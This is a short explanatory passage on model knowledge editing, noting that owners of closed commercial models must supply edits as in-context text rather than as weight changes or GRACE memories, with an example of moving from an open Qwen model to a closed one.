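Owners who use a closed model usually have to keep their edits outside its weights. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot feasibly edit the weights of commercial models, but supplying facts in the prompt needs no access to the weights. An owner who moves from the open Qwen3.8 to the closed Qwen4-Max can therefore bring a text list of edits, but not a GRACE memory or a set of weight changes.
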